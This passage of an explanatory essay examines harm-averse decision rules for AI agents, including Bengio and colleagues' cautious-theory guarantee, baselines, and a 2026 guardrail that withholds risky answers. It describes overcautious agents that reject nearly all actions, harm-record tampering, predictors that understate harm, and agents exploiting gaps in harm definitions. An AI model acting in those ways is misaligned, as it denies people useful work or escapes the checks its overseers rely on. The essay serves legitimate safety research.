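Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior weight on the true theory, then with probability at least 1 - δ the agent never drops the true theory. While the agent keeps it, the highest harm probability under any kept theory is at least the true harm probability. The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list from the start, and it may require great caution. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ at 5%, α must be below about 0.00005.

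Bengio and colleagues tested the method on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards. A reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion, which ended the run. Over 10,000 runs, an agent with a low α rejected almost every action, so it rarely caused an explosion but earned little. An agent with α close to 1 rejected few actions and often caused an explosion. With values in between, the method performed about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. They list limiting the excess caution as an unsolved problem.

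Data can make such an agent less cautious over time, as long as the theories disagree about what it will observe. Suppose an agent first thinks a drug's success rate is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, and then 80 of the first 100 patients recover. The odds are now more than 9,000 to 1 in favour of 80%. This matters at w = 1, where maximin would recommend the drug at 80% but not at 60%.

But as explained earlier, no trial can change the relative odds of the no-harm model and the 20% model. If the designers define harm as dying when one would otherwise have lived, a sufficiently cautious agent will probably keep both models however much data it collects. Its highest estimate of harm then stays near 20%, as it would under maximin.

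Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar case involving tampering. In one theory, the harm variable indicates whether harm has happened, and in another it indicates whether somebody has logged harm. The two theories make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so a cautious agent keeps both and can avoid actions that would corrupt the records. Unlike in the coupling case, faulty records would eventually make the predictions differ, but the data would then favour the wrong theory.

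If the designers define harm as death, the agent needs only the death rate under each action, which experiments can measure. But the agent then cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. Designers therefore have to choose between a definition that lets them determine harm from data and one that accounts for whether the agent's action caused the death.

### A baseline that is safe to fall back on

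A maximin agent falls back on the baseline whenever it is too unsure about harm, so the baseline must be acceptable. In the running example, the baseline is not to treat. Half of untreated patients die, and the agent counts none of these deaths as harm. If the baseline were to treat, withholding treatment would harm between 30 and 50 patients in 100 and benefit at most 20, so the agent would always treat. Whether the guarantee covers harm through inaction therefore depends on the baseline.

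Richens and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, which forbids a robot to let humanity "come to harm" through inaction. The law could forbid either causing harm by doing nothing or failing to provide a benefit.

A more recent proposal also depends on a safe fallback. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail estimates the odds of some harmful event with and without the release. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would multiply those odds by more than a set factor. For example, a limit of two would let a 1% risk rise to about 2%, or a 30% risk rise to about 46%.

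According to the paper, this comparison assumes that withholding is the cautious option. If silence carries its own risk, the limit needs a separate analysis, and a system that takes actions needs a cautious default action. Silence may be a reasonable default for a chatbot that declines to speculate. But if a system already running a hospital's drug pumps stops, patients could die, and a harm-averse rule with "do nothing" as its baseline would not count those deaths.

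The guardrail compares overall probabilities, so it does not limit counterfactual harm. If death is the harmful event, the guardrail would allow both treatments introduced at the start of the running example, because each lowers the risk of death from 50% to 20%.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also consider whether training might produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. Their main theorem shows that the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They give theoretical arguments that this product is small. Because the theorem measures danger by what the training data and prior support, it does not protect against a hazard that the data do not reveal.

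### A utility that measures the right things

The ratio guarantee covers only the harms that the utility function includes. In Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example, nobody who takes an antibiotic dies. If utility depends only on survival, both antibiotics help some patients and harm nobody, so an agent would prescribe one of them at any harm weight. The six-point scale also counts drug resistance and side effects. On that scale, the antibiotics harm many patients and do not raise the average score, so an agent that uses no treatment as the baseline would prescribe neither at any positive harm weight.

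This choice is harder for a general-purpose AI system than for a drug, because the system's actions can affect people in ways the designers did not list. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that a definition of harm that held up against a system optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They limit the danger by using the definition only in the guardrail, not as a training target. A harm-averse agent of the kind Richens and colleagues propose maximises its objective directly, so it would have more opportunity to exploit a gap in the definition.

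### Many decisions

If an AI system makes separate decisions for different people and each decision meets the ratio, the total does too, because expected benefits and harms add across people. But as with Jin and Egami's cap on the harm rate, the total harm can grow with the number of people the system reaches. At w = 1, a system that treats a million patients like those in the running example could harm 200,000 of them and save 500,000.

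A large number of patients also does not protect against a bad coupling. Chance differences between patients average out, but if the 20% model is true, it is true for all of them. A doctor who misjudges a drug affects a few hundred patients, whereas an AI system that applies one rule everywhere repeats the mistake for everybody.

Repeated decisions can also endanger a single person. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues calculate that a 10% risk of a fatal event at each of 25 steps gives a total risk of about 93%. This helps explain why, in their experiment, a limit of 10% per action led to many explosions even when the agent knew the true theory. To keep the total risk at 10% over 25 independent steps, each step's limit would have to be about 0.4%. For this reason, the 2026 guardrail has a limit for each answer and a separate standard for the whole deployment.

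A harm-averse agent would also need a separate limit on total harm. Designers would have to calculate that limit for the whole series of actions, because adding up the worst case at each step can greatly overstate the total, as the examples of repeated treatment showed. To do so, they would need to know whether the same people are likely to be harmed each time.
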